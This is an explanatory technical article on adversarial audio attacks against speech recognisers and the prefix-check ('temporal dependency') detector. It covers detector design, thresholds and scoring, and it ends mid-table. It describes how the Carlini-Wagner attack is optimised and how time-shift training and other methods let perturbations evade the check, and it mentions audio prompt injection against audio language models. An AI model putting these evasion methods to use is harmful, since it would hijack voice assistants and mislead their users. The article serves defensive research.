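# Detecting adversarial speech by comparing whole-clip and partial-clip transcriptions

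## Speech recognition and adversarial audio

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation programs and automatic meeting notes all depend on it. The software, or recogniser for short, is now nearly always a neural network trained on many hours of speech paired with transcripts.

A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can completely change its output. In speech recognition, such a change can produce a recording that people hear as one sentence and a recogniser transcribes as another. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, could make such a recording from any starting clip, for any phrase short enough to fit. Later that year Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a simple detection method that transcribes the whole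 clip and its first part separately, then flags the clip if the two texts disagree. Whether this should work depends on how a recogniser turns sound into text.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 of them per second. A single number means very little, so a recogniser first cuts the list into short slices, or frames, and works out how much energy each frame holds at each pitch. The recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked had 50 frames per second. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, which takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds, so its frames overlap.

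The network then turns each frame into probabilities. In simpler designs, there is one for each letter, one for the space, and one for a "blank" that means no new character. Speech is slow compared with the frame rate, so the same letter is usually the most probable for several frames in a row, and the sequence has to be shortened into readable text. The usual rule comes from connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method for recordings where nobody has marked which stretch of sound goes with which letter. The rule merges neighbouring repeats, then deletes the blanks. For example, the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Without the blanks between them, the two b's would merge into one.

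Many different sequences collapse into the same text. The probability of one sequence is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse into it.

Decoding is the search for the most probable text. An exact search is impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so recognisers approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most likely character in each frame and collapses the result. Beam search follows many candidate texts in parallel and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that collapse into each one. The two methods can return different texts. Suppose a clip has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "a". Greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty text, which has a probability of 0.36. The text "a" is more probable, at 0.64,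 because three sequences collapse into it (a and a, a and blank, blank and a).

Beam search can also use a language model, a second program that rates how plausible a string of words is. In one example from *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), the network alone produced "arther n tickets for the game", while adding the language model gave "are there any tickets for the game". A word in the transcript can therefore depend on the words around it as well as on the corresponding audio.

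### Sound from before and after

A speaker's mouth starts moving towards the next sound while still making the present one, so later sound carries information about the current letter. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) argues that a system that transcribes whole utterances at once has no reason to ignore this later sound. Using it adds delay, since the recogniser has to wait for it to arrive. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports excellent results from networks that run forwards only and notes that they are much easier to deploy, so dependence on later sound is common but not universal.

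Three families of recogniser matter for what follows, and they take in their surroundings in different ways.

DeepSpeech, the system of Hannun and colleagues, processes each frame together with its neighbours, typically five, seven or nine on each side. A later recurrent layer processes the clip in both directions, carrying a running summary each way, so the last syllable can in principle change the probabilities of the first letter. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version, which uses a different kind of recurrent unit.

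Wav2letter+ uses convolutional layers instead of recurrent ones. *Training Neural Speech Recognition Systems with Synthetic Speech Augmentation* (Li, Gadde and colleagues, 2018) describes a base model with 19 convolutional layers, each of which computes its output at one moment from a short window of the layer below. Stacking the layers widens the window, but each character still depends on only a limited stretch of sound around it. Like DeepSpeech, Wav2letter+ outputs characters and is trained with CTC.

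Whisper is a transformer, the same general design as today's large language models. It processes audio in 30-second segments. One half of the network, the encoder, relates every moment of the segment to every other moment. The other half, the decoder, writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the text already written. It gives probabilities for the next token, not for each letter in each audio frame.

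### Adversarial clips and the people who make them

An adversarial clip is a recording that an attacker has altered so that a speech recogniser outputs the wrong text, while people still hear the original or notice nothing wrong. The signal the attacker adds is called the perturbation. A benign clip has no such perturbation, though it may be noisy.

A targeted attack has to make the recogniser output a particular phrase that the attacker chose, such as an instruction to a voice assistant. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcription wrong. Carlini and Wagner saw little value in untargeted attacks because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" hardly helps an adversary. Their objection is fair for a one-letter error, but less fair for newer attacks that add enough noise to ruin a whole transcript.

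Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and its parameters, and can calculate exactly how each number in the recording affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at best submit clips and read the outputs, or build a clip that fools another recogniser and hope it also fools the target. An attacker may know everything about the recogniser but not know that a detector is in use. An attack designed to evade a known defence is called an adaptive attack.

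### The Carlini and Wagner attack

This is the standard case in the literature. It is targeted and white-box, and it assumes that the altered file goes straight into the recogniser; played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, the 2018 clips lost their effect. Write x for the original clip, δ for the perturbation and t for the target phrase. The attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the peak loudness of δ held below a limit τ.

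The first term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers added to the clip, and it keeps the perturbation quiet. The second term, ℓ, is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target phrase. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and nearly 14 when it is one in a million. The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to the first term. If c is too small, the perturbation is quiet but the recogniser still transcribes the clip correctly, and if c is too large, the attack works but the perturbation is louder than necessary.

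The search uses ordinary gradient descent. The attacker works backwards through the network and the frame computation to calculate how the loss responds to a tiny change in each number in the recording, then adjusts all the numbers at once, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. Once the recording transcribes to the target phrase, the attacker lowers the limit τ and continues until the search finds no solution. The changes are fitted to the transcription of the complete clip, and the formula doesn't account for how part of the clip would be transcribed on its own.

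Carlini and Wagner tried this on 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong phrases for each clip. Every attempt succeeded, meaning the output matched the wrong phrase exactly. They measured the loudness of δ in decibels relative to the clip, comparing the largest number in δ with the largest in x; every 20 dB is a factor of ten. The mean was −31 dB, a peak about one thirty-fifth as high as that of the speech, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB, about a sixth of the speech's peak and probably audible, to −45 dB. Longer target phrases needed a louder δ, by roughly 0.1 dB per extra character.

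They also tried a refined loss. The CTC loss keeps raising the probability of letters that already match the target, which adds unnecessary perturbation, so the refined loss stops once a letter is more probable than every alternative. This lowered the mean perturbation to −38 dB, but the clips are only guaranteed to work against greedy decoding. Beam search often produced a transcription close to the target but not identical to it.

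Later papers write the same attack slightly differently. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) applies c to the noise term instead of the loss, so a larger c makes the perturbation quieter. It also reports decibels as positive numbers, so "33" in its tables means a perturbation 33 dB below the speech.

### Measuring how wrong a text is

The word error rate (WER) is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference text. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation for characters. In another Deep Speech example, the network output "what is the weather like in bostin right now" when the speaker had said "boston". The WER is 11% because one of the nine words is wrong, while the CER is only 2% because one of the 44 characters, counting spaces, is wrong. Insertions count as errors,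 so either rate can exceed 100%. If the reference is "stop" and the output is "do not stop", the WER is 200%.

The reference transcript used to calculate word error rate (WER) can be something other than what the speaker said. In a targeted attack, it can be the attacker's chosen phrase, so a WER of zero means the attack fully succeeded. It can also be a second output of the same recogniser, which removes the need to know the true words. WER is an imprecise measure in all these uses because it counts harmless formatting differences as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the formatting before comparison cut WER by as much as half on some test sets.

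Better recognisers have not made the attacks go away. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on three variants of Whisper and forced the exact target phrase on 100, 92 and 100 clips out of 100. Audio language models, which answer or act on speech instead of merely writing it down, are exposed as well:

- Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made one such model, Qwen2-Audio, output chosen commands in every trial, from two to four seconds of noise with no speech in it.
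- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, report average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 models.

All of those figures come from attackers with access to the model's parameters. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) worked without that access and raised the WER of seven recognisers, three of them commercial, from about 2–4% to between 20% and 64% on one English test set. Their attack is untargeted, and they claim only that listeners find the noise acceptable, not that it is inaudible. People can still understand the words in attacked audio. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), human listeners transcribed attacked clips with a WER of 5.47%.

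### Repairing a clip and detecting it

A defender can try to recover the correct transcription or only detect the attack. Recovery usually means processing the audio before recognition, for example by smoothing it or by lowering and then restoring its sampling rate, in the hope of disrupting the perturbation while preserving the speech. The natural measure is WER or CER against the true words, and it must be computed on benign clips too, because the processing also alters them. When Yang and colleagues lowered and restored the sampling rate of clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the error fell to 0.40 times its original value on adversarial clips but rose to 3.87 times its original value on benign ones.

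Detection checks whether a transcription can be trusted, without changing it. A detector gives each clip a suspicion score and flags clips that score above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign clips that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial clips that it flags. Suppose four benign clips score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and four adversarial clips score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

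| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 0.25 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 0.55 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.7 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random adversarial clip scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. In the example, the adversarial clip scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The exception is the pair in which the adversarial clip scores 0.3 and the benign clip 0.5. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

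Yang and colleagues score their detector mainly by AUC, as do most papers that compare their own detectors with it. AUC is convenient because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but it can overstate how well a detector would work in practice. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that flag half of all benign recordings, whereas a working detector has to run at one threshold. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues suggest using benign clips alone to choose a threshold that keeps false positives rare. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks when their thresholds are set this way.

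## How the prefix check is built

Yang and colleagues released their detector in September 2018 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2019. They named it temporal dependency (TD) detection because each stretch of speech depends on the sound around it. A plainer name is "prefix check", because the method compares the beginnings, or prefixes, of two transcriptions.

If a recogniser receives only the first half of an unaltered recording, it should transcribe roughly the first half of the sentence. Pin-Yu Chen, one of the four authors, said in TechTalks' *Protecting AI models against audio adversarial attacks* (2019) that the partial transcription should look like a "chopped off version" of the complete one. The two transcriptions of an adversarial clip should disagree, because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the complete recording.

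The defender first chooses a cut point k, which is the fraction of the clip to keep, and a threshold. Each incoming clip then goes through five steps:

1. Transcribe the whole clip. The result is the whole text.
2. Transcribe only the first k of the clip. The result is the partial text.
3. Shorten the whole text to the length of the partial text.
4. Compute a distance between the two.
5. Flag the clip if the distance is above the threshold.

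Step 3 shortens the whole text to the length of the partial text rather than to a fraction k of its own length. People pause and change speed, so half of a recording rarely holds exactly half of the words. However, the check ignores how much text the first part of the recording produced, so a one-word partial text matches perfectly if the whole text starts with the same word.

### The three distances

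Yang and colleagues tried three ways of comparing the texts: WER, CER and the longest common prefix (LCP), which is the longest opening stretch that two texts share exactly. They don't specify in their paper whether "length" in step 3 means words or characters, and the choice can change the score. Suppose the whole text is "this is an adversarial example" and the partial text is "thes on adequate", which has three words and 16 characters. Cutting the whole text to three words leaves "this is an", and the WER is 3/3. Cutting it to 16 characters leaves "this is an adver", which has four words, so the WER is 4/3 or 4/4, depending on which text is the reference.

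Yang and colleagues' published code shows how the prefix check is built. The whole text has the words a₁ … aₙ, the partial text has the words b₁ … bₘ, and r is the smaller of n and m.

- WER = (word edits needed to turn a₁ … aᵣ into b₁ … bᵣ) / r.
- CER = the same calculation on letters, after deleting the spaces from both texts. Here r is the number of letters in the shorter text.
- LCP ratio = p / max(n, m), where p is the number of words, counted from the start, before the first mismatch.

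For WER and CER, the code shortens both texts to the length of the shorter one. The shorter one is usually the partial text, so the result is the same as in step 3. Because the shortened texts are equally long, neither score can exceed 1, unlike an ordinary error rate.

Deleting the spaces means that CER doesn't depend on where one word ends and the next begins. Suppose the whole text starts "then good bye said" and the partial text is "then goodbye said the". The recogniser wrote the same sounds with one fewer space, so the CER is 0. The WER is 3/4, because the joined word counts as an error and shifts every later word out of position. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a re-examination of published defences, uses the CER version of the check and confirms from the authors' source code that it leaves out spaces.

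The LCP ratio works in the opposite direction, so a low value is suspicious. It also skips step 3. The code compares the partial text with the full whole-clip text and divides by the length of the longer one, so a perfectly consistent clip cut in half scores around 0.5 rather than 1.

This makes the ratio a poor measure of consistency. On their project page, Yang and colleagues give a benign clip that transcribes as "and then what happens then", and its first half as "and then". The texts agree completely, but the LCP ratio is only 2/5. Another of their benign clips has a wrong word in the partial text and still scores 5/10, because more of its speech comes before the cut. The ratio therefore depends on both whether the texts agree and how the speaker spread the words over the recording. This may partly explain why it separated benign from adversarial clips less well than WER and CER did.

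### The example by hand

Yang and colleagues print the transcriptions of one benign clip and three adversarial clips, whose target phrases are short, medium and long. All four examples use k = 1/2. The scores below come from applying the released code's formulas to these transcriptions.

| Clip | Whole text | Partial text | WER | CER | LCP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1/6 | 1/22 | 5/10 |
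| Short target | hey google | he is | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0/2 |
| Medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3/3 | 10/14 | 0/5 |
| Long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer | 3/3 | 8/12 | 0/7 |

For the benign clip, the partial text has six words, so we compare it with the first six words of the whole text, "then good bye said the rats". They differ only in the last word, which is "raps" in the partial text, so the WER is 1/6, or about 0.17. Without spaces, the partial text has 22 letters and one differs, which gives a CER of 1/22, or about 0.05. The first five words match and the whole text has ten words, so the LCP ratio is 5/10.

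For the clip with the medium target, the check compares "this is an" with "thes on adequate". No word matches, so the WER is 3/3. The CER is lower, at 10/14, because "thes" shares three of its four letters with "this" and a few later letters also match.

In these four clips, any WER threshold from 1/6 up to just below 1 separates benign from adversarial, as does any CER threshold from 1/22 up to just below 1/2. The range is narrower for CER because two unrelated English phrases nearly always share some letters but less often share whole words. But a small transcription error in a benign clip raises CER less than WER. The cut probably fell in or near the word "rats", and one wrong letter added 1/6 to the benign clip's WER but only 1/22 to its CER.

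A defender could also drop the last word of the partial text before comparing, since the cut is most likely to damage that word. The benign WER would fall to 0/5, and the medium target's would stay at 2/2. The released code doesn't do this, and dropping the word would further shorten partial texts that are already short.

### Other details in the code

For both transcriptions, the script gives the recogniser the full list of samples and a length. To get the partial transcription, it passes a smaller length instead of trimming the audio file. A four-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has 64,000 samples, which the script converts into 199 frames of 20 milliseconds. With k = 1/2, it passes a length of 32,000 samples, or 99 frames.

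This differs slightly from cutting the recording. If DeepSpeech, the recogniser in these experiments, takes each frame's neighbours (up to nine on each side) from the full list of samples, the last frames before the cut still contain up to 180 milliseconds of sound from after it, which a trimmed file would lack. This can directly affect only the end of the partial text, but errors in benign clips tend to occur there, so rebuilding the check with trimmed files may give slightly different scores.

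Decoding uses a beam search that keeps 1,000 candidate texts. It has no language model, so non-words such as "thes" stay in the output. A language model might repair a damaged last word or replace it with a different real word, so adding one could raise or lower benign scores.

A more serious problem arises when the partial text is empty because the recogniser finds no speech before the cut, for instance when the speaker starts late. WER and CER then become zero divided by zero, and the code returns an undefined value. In most programming languages, comparing an undefined value with a threshold gives false, so a detector that flags scores above the threshold would accept the clip. The LCP ratio of the same clip is 0, the most suspicious value possible. Whoever deploys the check therefore has to decide how to handle an empty text.

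The code stores edit counts as 8-bit integers, which can't go above 255, so longer texts need a different number type. It also treats two words as equal only if every character matches. This caused no trouble with DeepSpeech, which outputs only lower-case letters, spaces and apostrophes. But a recogniser that writes punctuation might end the partial text with a full stop, and "rats." would not match "rats". The defender should remove punctuation and convert both texts to lower case before comparing them.

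### Where to cut

Yang and colleagues used k = 1/2 for most of their experiments and also tried 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. All three distances did best at 4/5, but not by much. With WER, the AUC rose from 0.930 at 1/2 to 0.955 at 4/5. The test used only 50 benign and 50 adversarial clips, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

A very small k leaves too little text to compare. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, kept k at 0.3 or above so that the partial clip would contain some transcribable speech. A very large k makes the partial clip almost identical to the whole clip, so the perturbation works on both and the check fails.

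Both problems appear in partial transcriptions that Liu and Ditzler published for clips made with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The table shows transcriptions of two of these clips at several cut points, with the WER calculated using the formula in the released code.

| k | Partial text, target "hello google" | WER | Partial text, target "this is an adversarial example" | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
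| 0.35 | (empty) | undefined | the man averk | 3/3 |
| 0.5 | ilo | 1/1 | the man everycont oude | 4/4 |
| 0.75 | elotgole | 1/1 | this i an adversariral | 2/4 |
| 0.9 | hello google | 0/2 | the maan edvery contisarial examply | 5/5 |
| 0.95 | hello google | 0/2 | the i an edvery conti oudisarial exampley | 4/5 |

The short phrase produces no text at 0.35, although that is above the 0.3 limit. At 0.9 it is transcribed intact, and the check detects no problem. The longer phrase stays garbled even when only a twentieth of the clip is missing. In the last row, its partial text has seven words and its whole text has five, so the code has to shorten the partial text instead of the whole text.

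The WER for the longer phrase also doesn't fall steadily as k grows. It drops to 0.5 at k = 0.75 and returns to 1 at k = 0.9. A single cut can therefore fall where the WER is low and miss the attack, which is a reason to use several. The defender could compute a score at each cut point and take the average or the highest. Taking the highest would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, since a high score at any one cut would be enough to flag a benign clip. Yang and colleagues scored one cut at a time.

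They also considered drawing k at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each clip, mainly to make the cut hard for an informed attacker to predict. Benign scores depend on how many words come before the cut, so with random cuts the defender has to set the threshold on benign clips that went through the same random procedure. The bottom of the range is also below Liu and Ditzler's limit, and empty partial texts will be more common there.

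Keeping the start of the clip is simplest because both texts begin at the same moment. If the defender kept the end, the comparison would have to run backwards from the last word. A piece from the middle would be even harder to compare, since nothing in the two texts marks where it belongs. Keeping a later part may still help, though. Removing the end of a clip interferes with DeepSpeech's backward running summary. Liu and Ditzler point out that removing the beginning would interfere with the forward one, and that the 2018 experiments did not test this.

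Another weakness of keeping only the start is that words after the cut are never scored. In the interview with TechTalks, Chen described a broader version that splits the clip into two or more parts and transcribes each separately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives readers a similar variant as an exercise, which transcribes the left and right halves, joins the two texts, and checks whether the result equals the transcription of the whole clip. This covers the complete sentence, but a cut in the middle of a word can now damage the text on both sides, so requiring exact equality would flag many benign recordings. The check would still need a distance measure and a threshold.

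### Setting the threshold

The released script computes the AUC and sets no threshold. Yang and colleagues used a yes-or-no rule in one experiment, on CommanderSong, an attack that hides voice commands in pop songs. They checked only whether the transcription of the first half was consistent with that of the whole clip. If any mismatch counts as inconsistent, the threshold is effectively zero, and the benign clip about the rats would fail too.

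A defender can choose a better threshold with a collection of ordinary recordings. For example, to flag at most 1% of 200 recordings, the defender runs the check on all of them and sets the threshold at the third-highest score, so that at most two clips can score above it. The recordings should resemble those the system will receive in use. The recogniser, the distance and the cut point must also be the same as in use, because each changes the benign scores.

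In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues describe a smoother alternative for their own detector. They fit a bell curve to the benign scores and flag a clip when its score is too improbable under that curve. *Precision-Varying Prediction*, also by Pizarro and colleagues, applies the same general idea to a detector that, like the prefix check, computes its score from WERs between transcriptions. That detector flags a clip if its score deviates significantly from the benign distribution.

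A bell curve is probably a bad fit for the prefix check's scores, because many benign clips will score exactly 0 and the rest will spread out above it. WER can also take only a few values on a short text. With six words the possible scores are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on, so a threshold of 0.25 allows one wrong word, while with three words it allows none. Setting the threshold from the sorted scores doesn't remove this coarseness, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. CER has finer steps, which give the defender more room to adjust the threshold.

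In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues used the prefix check as a baseline and chose its threshold on a separate validation set. They looked for the threshold with the highest false positive rate below 1%, if one was available, that still caught at least half of the attacks. Requiring a minimum detection rate is sensible for comparing detectors, but it requires adversarial clips. A defender who has none can only control the false positive rate and must accept the resulting detection rate.

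### Cost and requirements

If transcription work grows in proportion to clip length, the check takes 1 + k times as much work as transcribing the clip once. For a four-second clip, that means transcribing six seconds of audio when k = 1/2 and 7.2 seconds when k = 4/5. Comparing the texts adds very little work. For the benign example, the CER calculation fills in a 22-by-22 grid of small numbers.

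Computation isn't proportional to clip length in every recogniser. In a transformer, the computation that relates every moment to every other grows with the square of the length, so half a clip needs only a quarter as much of it. But Whisper pads short recordings with silence to 30 seconds, so its encoder does as much work on two seconds of speech as on four. For such clips, the check takes close to the computation of two full transcriptions. The joined-halves variant also takes about two transcriptions' worth where computation is proportional to length, one for the whole clip and one for its two halves together.

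The two transcriptions don't depend on each other, so a defender with spare hardware can run them at the same time and add almost no delay. They can't start until the recording ends, because the clip's midpoint isn't known before then.

The defender can build the prefix check without retraining the recogniser or using adversarial clips. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on benign and adversarial clips, and it performed much worse than the prefix check. The defender also doesn't need the recogniser's parameters or output probabilities. The check uses only the two transcriptions, so a company that rents speech recognition from another provider could run it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which presents an attack and tests it against the check, describes the method as light-weight and simple.

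The prefix check needs a recogniser that returns the same text for the same audio every time. Otherwise, some of the differences between the two transcriptions come from the recogniser's own variation rather than from the cut. The recording must also contain enough speech to divide, so Yang and colleagues left one-second clips of single commands, such as "yes" and "stop", out of their tests.

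## Why a manipulated clip should transcribe inconsistently

Yang and colleagues offered their reason for expecting the prefix check to work as a hypothesis, and supported it mainly by showing that the detector did work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Cutting the end off honest speech barely changes the text of its beginning.
2. The attacker optimises the perturbation for the whole clip at once.
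3. Removing part of the clip removes context on which the forced text depends.
4. What the recogniser then outputs differs from the start of the forced text.

The argument covers targeted attacks only, since an untargeted attack has no particular phrase to hold in place.

The method assumes that benign speech is transcribed consistently, even if inaccurately. DeepSpeech transcribed one of Yang and colleagues' benign clips as "and he leaned against the wa lost in reveriey", and its first half as "and he leaned against the wa". It lost the end of "wall" both times, so the transcriptions agree and the clip passes the check. A recogniser trained on benign recordings should behave this way, because the sound at a given moment mostly determines the letter, and the surrounding audio matters when two letters are nearly tied. Cutting through a word can still change how it is transcribed, as with "rats"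 and "raps", so the assumption holds for most of the text but not for every clip.

The premise about the attacker is true of the standard attack by construction. Carlini and Wagner adjust the whole recording at once, whereas earlier hidden voice commands were built one frame at a time. The loss does not require the sound that produces a letter to be close to that letter, so a sound near the end may help produce a word near the beginning. The premise is false for an attacker who also optimises the transcription of the partial clip.

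After the cut, the transcription could return to the speaker's real words, turn to nonsense, or keep the start of the forced phrase. Only the last would pass the check. The published examples mostly look like damaged versions of the forced phrase. When Liu and Ditzler removed the last twentieth of a clip that transcribed as "hello google please cancel my medical appointment", DeepSpeech returned "elli google pleas i caace hy memalunt". The perturbation clearly kept some of its effect, but not enough for the two transcriptions to match letter for letter.

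The remaining premise, about lost context, is the one people explain in different ways, partly because of the method's name.

### Three meanings of "temporal dependency"

Yang and colleagues introduce temporal dependency as a property of sound and give "correlations in consecutive waveform segments" as their example. A vowel lasts for many vibrations of the vocal cords, so one short slice of a recording predicts the next. Measuring this correlation doesn't require a speech recogniser.

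The prefix check doesn't measure the correlations in the sound. If a recogniser transcribed every frame in isolation, cutting a clip would never change the text before the cut, so every clip would pass, however badly an attacker had disturbed those correlations.

Liu and Ditzler also describe temporal dependency as an innate property of audio, but they analyse it as something the recogniser does. A recurrent network carries information between moments in its internal states, and a transformer does so through attention, the computation that relates every moment to every other. Yang and colleagues say an adversarial clip fails the check because it has lost temporal dependency, yet Liu and Ditzler get their clips past the check by suppressing temporal dependency. The two claims can't be about the same quantity, but they are compatible if Yang and colleagues mean correlations in the sound and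 Liu and Ditzler mean the recogniser's reliance on its states.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues use a third meaning in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020). They measure how closely the altered waveform follows the shape of the original, using a cross-correlation coefficient that equals 1 when the shapes are identical. On three recordings, clips from the standard attack scored about 0.92 and clips from their own attack scored at least 0.99.

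This number depends heavily on how loud the noise is. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, the coefficient is 1/√(1 + e), where e is the noise's energy as a fraction of the speech's energy. A coefficient of 0.92 then corresponds to noise with 18% of the speech's energy, and 0.99 to noise with 2%. Computing the coefficient also requires the original recording, which a defender doesn't have.

The prefix check comes closest to measuring how much the recogniser relies on other moments in the clip. However, the partial clip keeps all the earlier sound, so the check can reveal only how the text depends on later sound, and only when that dependence is strong enough to change letters. A clip whose first word depends heavily on the clip's last syllable scores zero if the word is transcribed the same way after the cut.

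### How a cut at the end can change the beginning

Liu and Ditzler explain the inconsistency through the backward direction of DeepSpeech's recurrent layer. At frame t, the layer computes several quantities of the form

ζ(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₊₁),

where xₜ is the input from that frame, hₜ₊₁ is the state passed back from the following frame (the running summary of later sound), W and U are fixed weights, and ζ squashes the result into a limited range.

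When DeepSpeech transcribes the whole clip, the backward state at the midpoint summarises the second half. When it transcribes only the first half, the backward pass starts at the midpoint from an empty state, so every backward state before the cut can change. Liu and Ditzler argue that the transcription of unaltered speech withstands this change because the speech keeps most of its structure. The attacker, however, tuned the sound to produce the desired letters with the states from the complete clip, not with the changed states.

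How far the change travels depends on the forget gate, a part of the layer that multiplies the stored summary by a number between 0 and 1 at each frame. If that number is always 0.95, 8% of the original content remains after one second, or 50 frames, compared with 61% if it is always 0.99. A recurrent layer can thus carry a disturbance across much of a four-second clip or lose most of it within a second.

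The garbled "hello google" example suggests that cutting the end of a clip can change how its beginning is transcribed. Liu and Ditzler used that target for clips of 4.5 to 7.8 seconds, so the missing twentieth lasted between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Yet removing it changed the first word from "hello" to "elli". DeepSpeech's other layers reach at most 180 milliseconds to either side, so the backward states are the only plausible route from the end of that clip to its first word, unless some earlier step averages over the whole recording.

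Liu and Ditzler did not measure the states before and after a cut, so their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The strongest evidence is that clips made by their attack, which penalises reliance on the backward states, are much harder to detect with this check.

### Fragility under any small change

In a simpler explanation, time plays no special part. The standard attack keeps lowering the limit on the perturbation until the search fails, so the final clip is by design close to failure. Carlini and Wagner report that trivial modifications undo such clips, including random noise too faint to change the transcription of normal speech. On this view, many other disturbances would work as well as cutting the clip.

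Experiments with time shifts show this fragility most clearly. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples (0.05 seconds) of silence to the start of four clips made with the Carlini and Wagner attack. DeepSpeech transcribed the attack clips exactly as the target phrases without added silence, but with it the output differed from the target by as many as 30 character edits, for targets of 22 to 51 characters.

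The silence itself is harmless, but it shifts the speech relative to the boundaries between frames. DeepSpeech advances 320 samples per frame, so a delay of 160 samples puts each boundary halfway through what used to be a frame, while a delay of 320 or 640 restores the original division. Dörr and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in eight clips from another attack on a different recogniser, Lingvo, where the errors rose and fell every 512 samples, Lingvo's frame step. The perturbations had overfitted to one exact placement of the frames.

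The remedy was cheap. At each step of the optimisation, Dörr and colleagues added 320 samples of silence, divided at random between the front and the back of the clip. After N steps, the expected number of different placements is

320 · (1 − (319/320)ᴺ),

which is 306 of the possible 320 when N is 1,000. Three of the four retrained clips gave the exact target at every delay they tried, and the fourth was at most one character off. They aimed for the same level of distortion as in the original attack, so the clips became sturdier without a larger allowance for noise.

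Later work suggests the same is true of recognisers with no recurrent layer. Sadasivan and colleagues shifted their attack audio for Qwen2-Audio, whose audio component comes from Whisper, by moving a piece of random length from the front to the back. Audio optimised without such shifts stopped working when shifted, while audio optimised with them kept working. They give no success rates for this comparison, and their shifts could be as long as the whole clip, so the result doesn't show how small a shift is enough to break an attack. Audio optimised with shifts alone still failed every time they played it through a loudspeaker and recorded it on a phone.

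In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played each attack clip ten times through a loudspeaker to Wav2Vec2, a transformer-based recogniser. A clip optimised with random time shifts produced the exact target four times, with a word error rate of 9% against the target. One optimised without them produced it once, with an error rate of 24%. This is weak evidence on its own because there was only one clip per condition, but it agrees with the other evidence.

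However, a time shift alters nearly every frame in the clip, while the prefix check leaves the early frames unchanged, because removing the end doesn't move the frame boundaries before the cut. The shift experiments therefore show that these attacks break easily, but they don't explain how removing the end could change the transcription of the beginning. For that to happen, the later audio must also affect how the recogniser transcribes the earlier audio. Liu and Ditzler's explanation covers how it does, and the attacks' fragility explains why a modest effect is enough to alter the text.

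A defender who kept the end of the clip instead of the start could cause both disturbances at once, because cutting samples from the start also shifts every remaining frame boundary unless the number cut is a multiple of 320.

### Recognisers without recurrence

If the recurrent-state explanation is literally true, the check should do little on a recogniser with no recurrent layer. But if the check works because the adversarial perturbation is fragile, it should still work on such a recogniser, as long as the end of the clip can influence the transcription of the beginning in some other way.

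In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues ran the check on seven recognisers, using clips of at most five seconds. Three contain LSTMs, the type of recurrent layer DeepSpeech uses. The other four have no recurrence and use attention to relate distant moments. The table gives results for the standard attack and for a "masked" attack, which begins the same way but then reshapes the noise so that louder parts of the recording hide it from listeners. The decibel figures are averages, and a smaller number means a louder perturbation.

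| Recogniser | Standard attack: dB below speech | Standard attack: AUC | Masked attack: dB below speech | Masked attack: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
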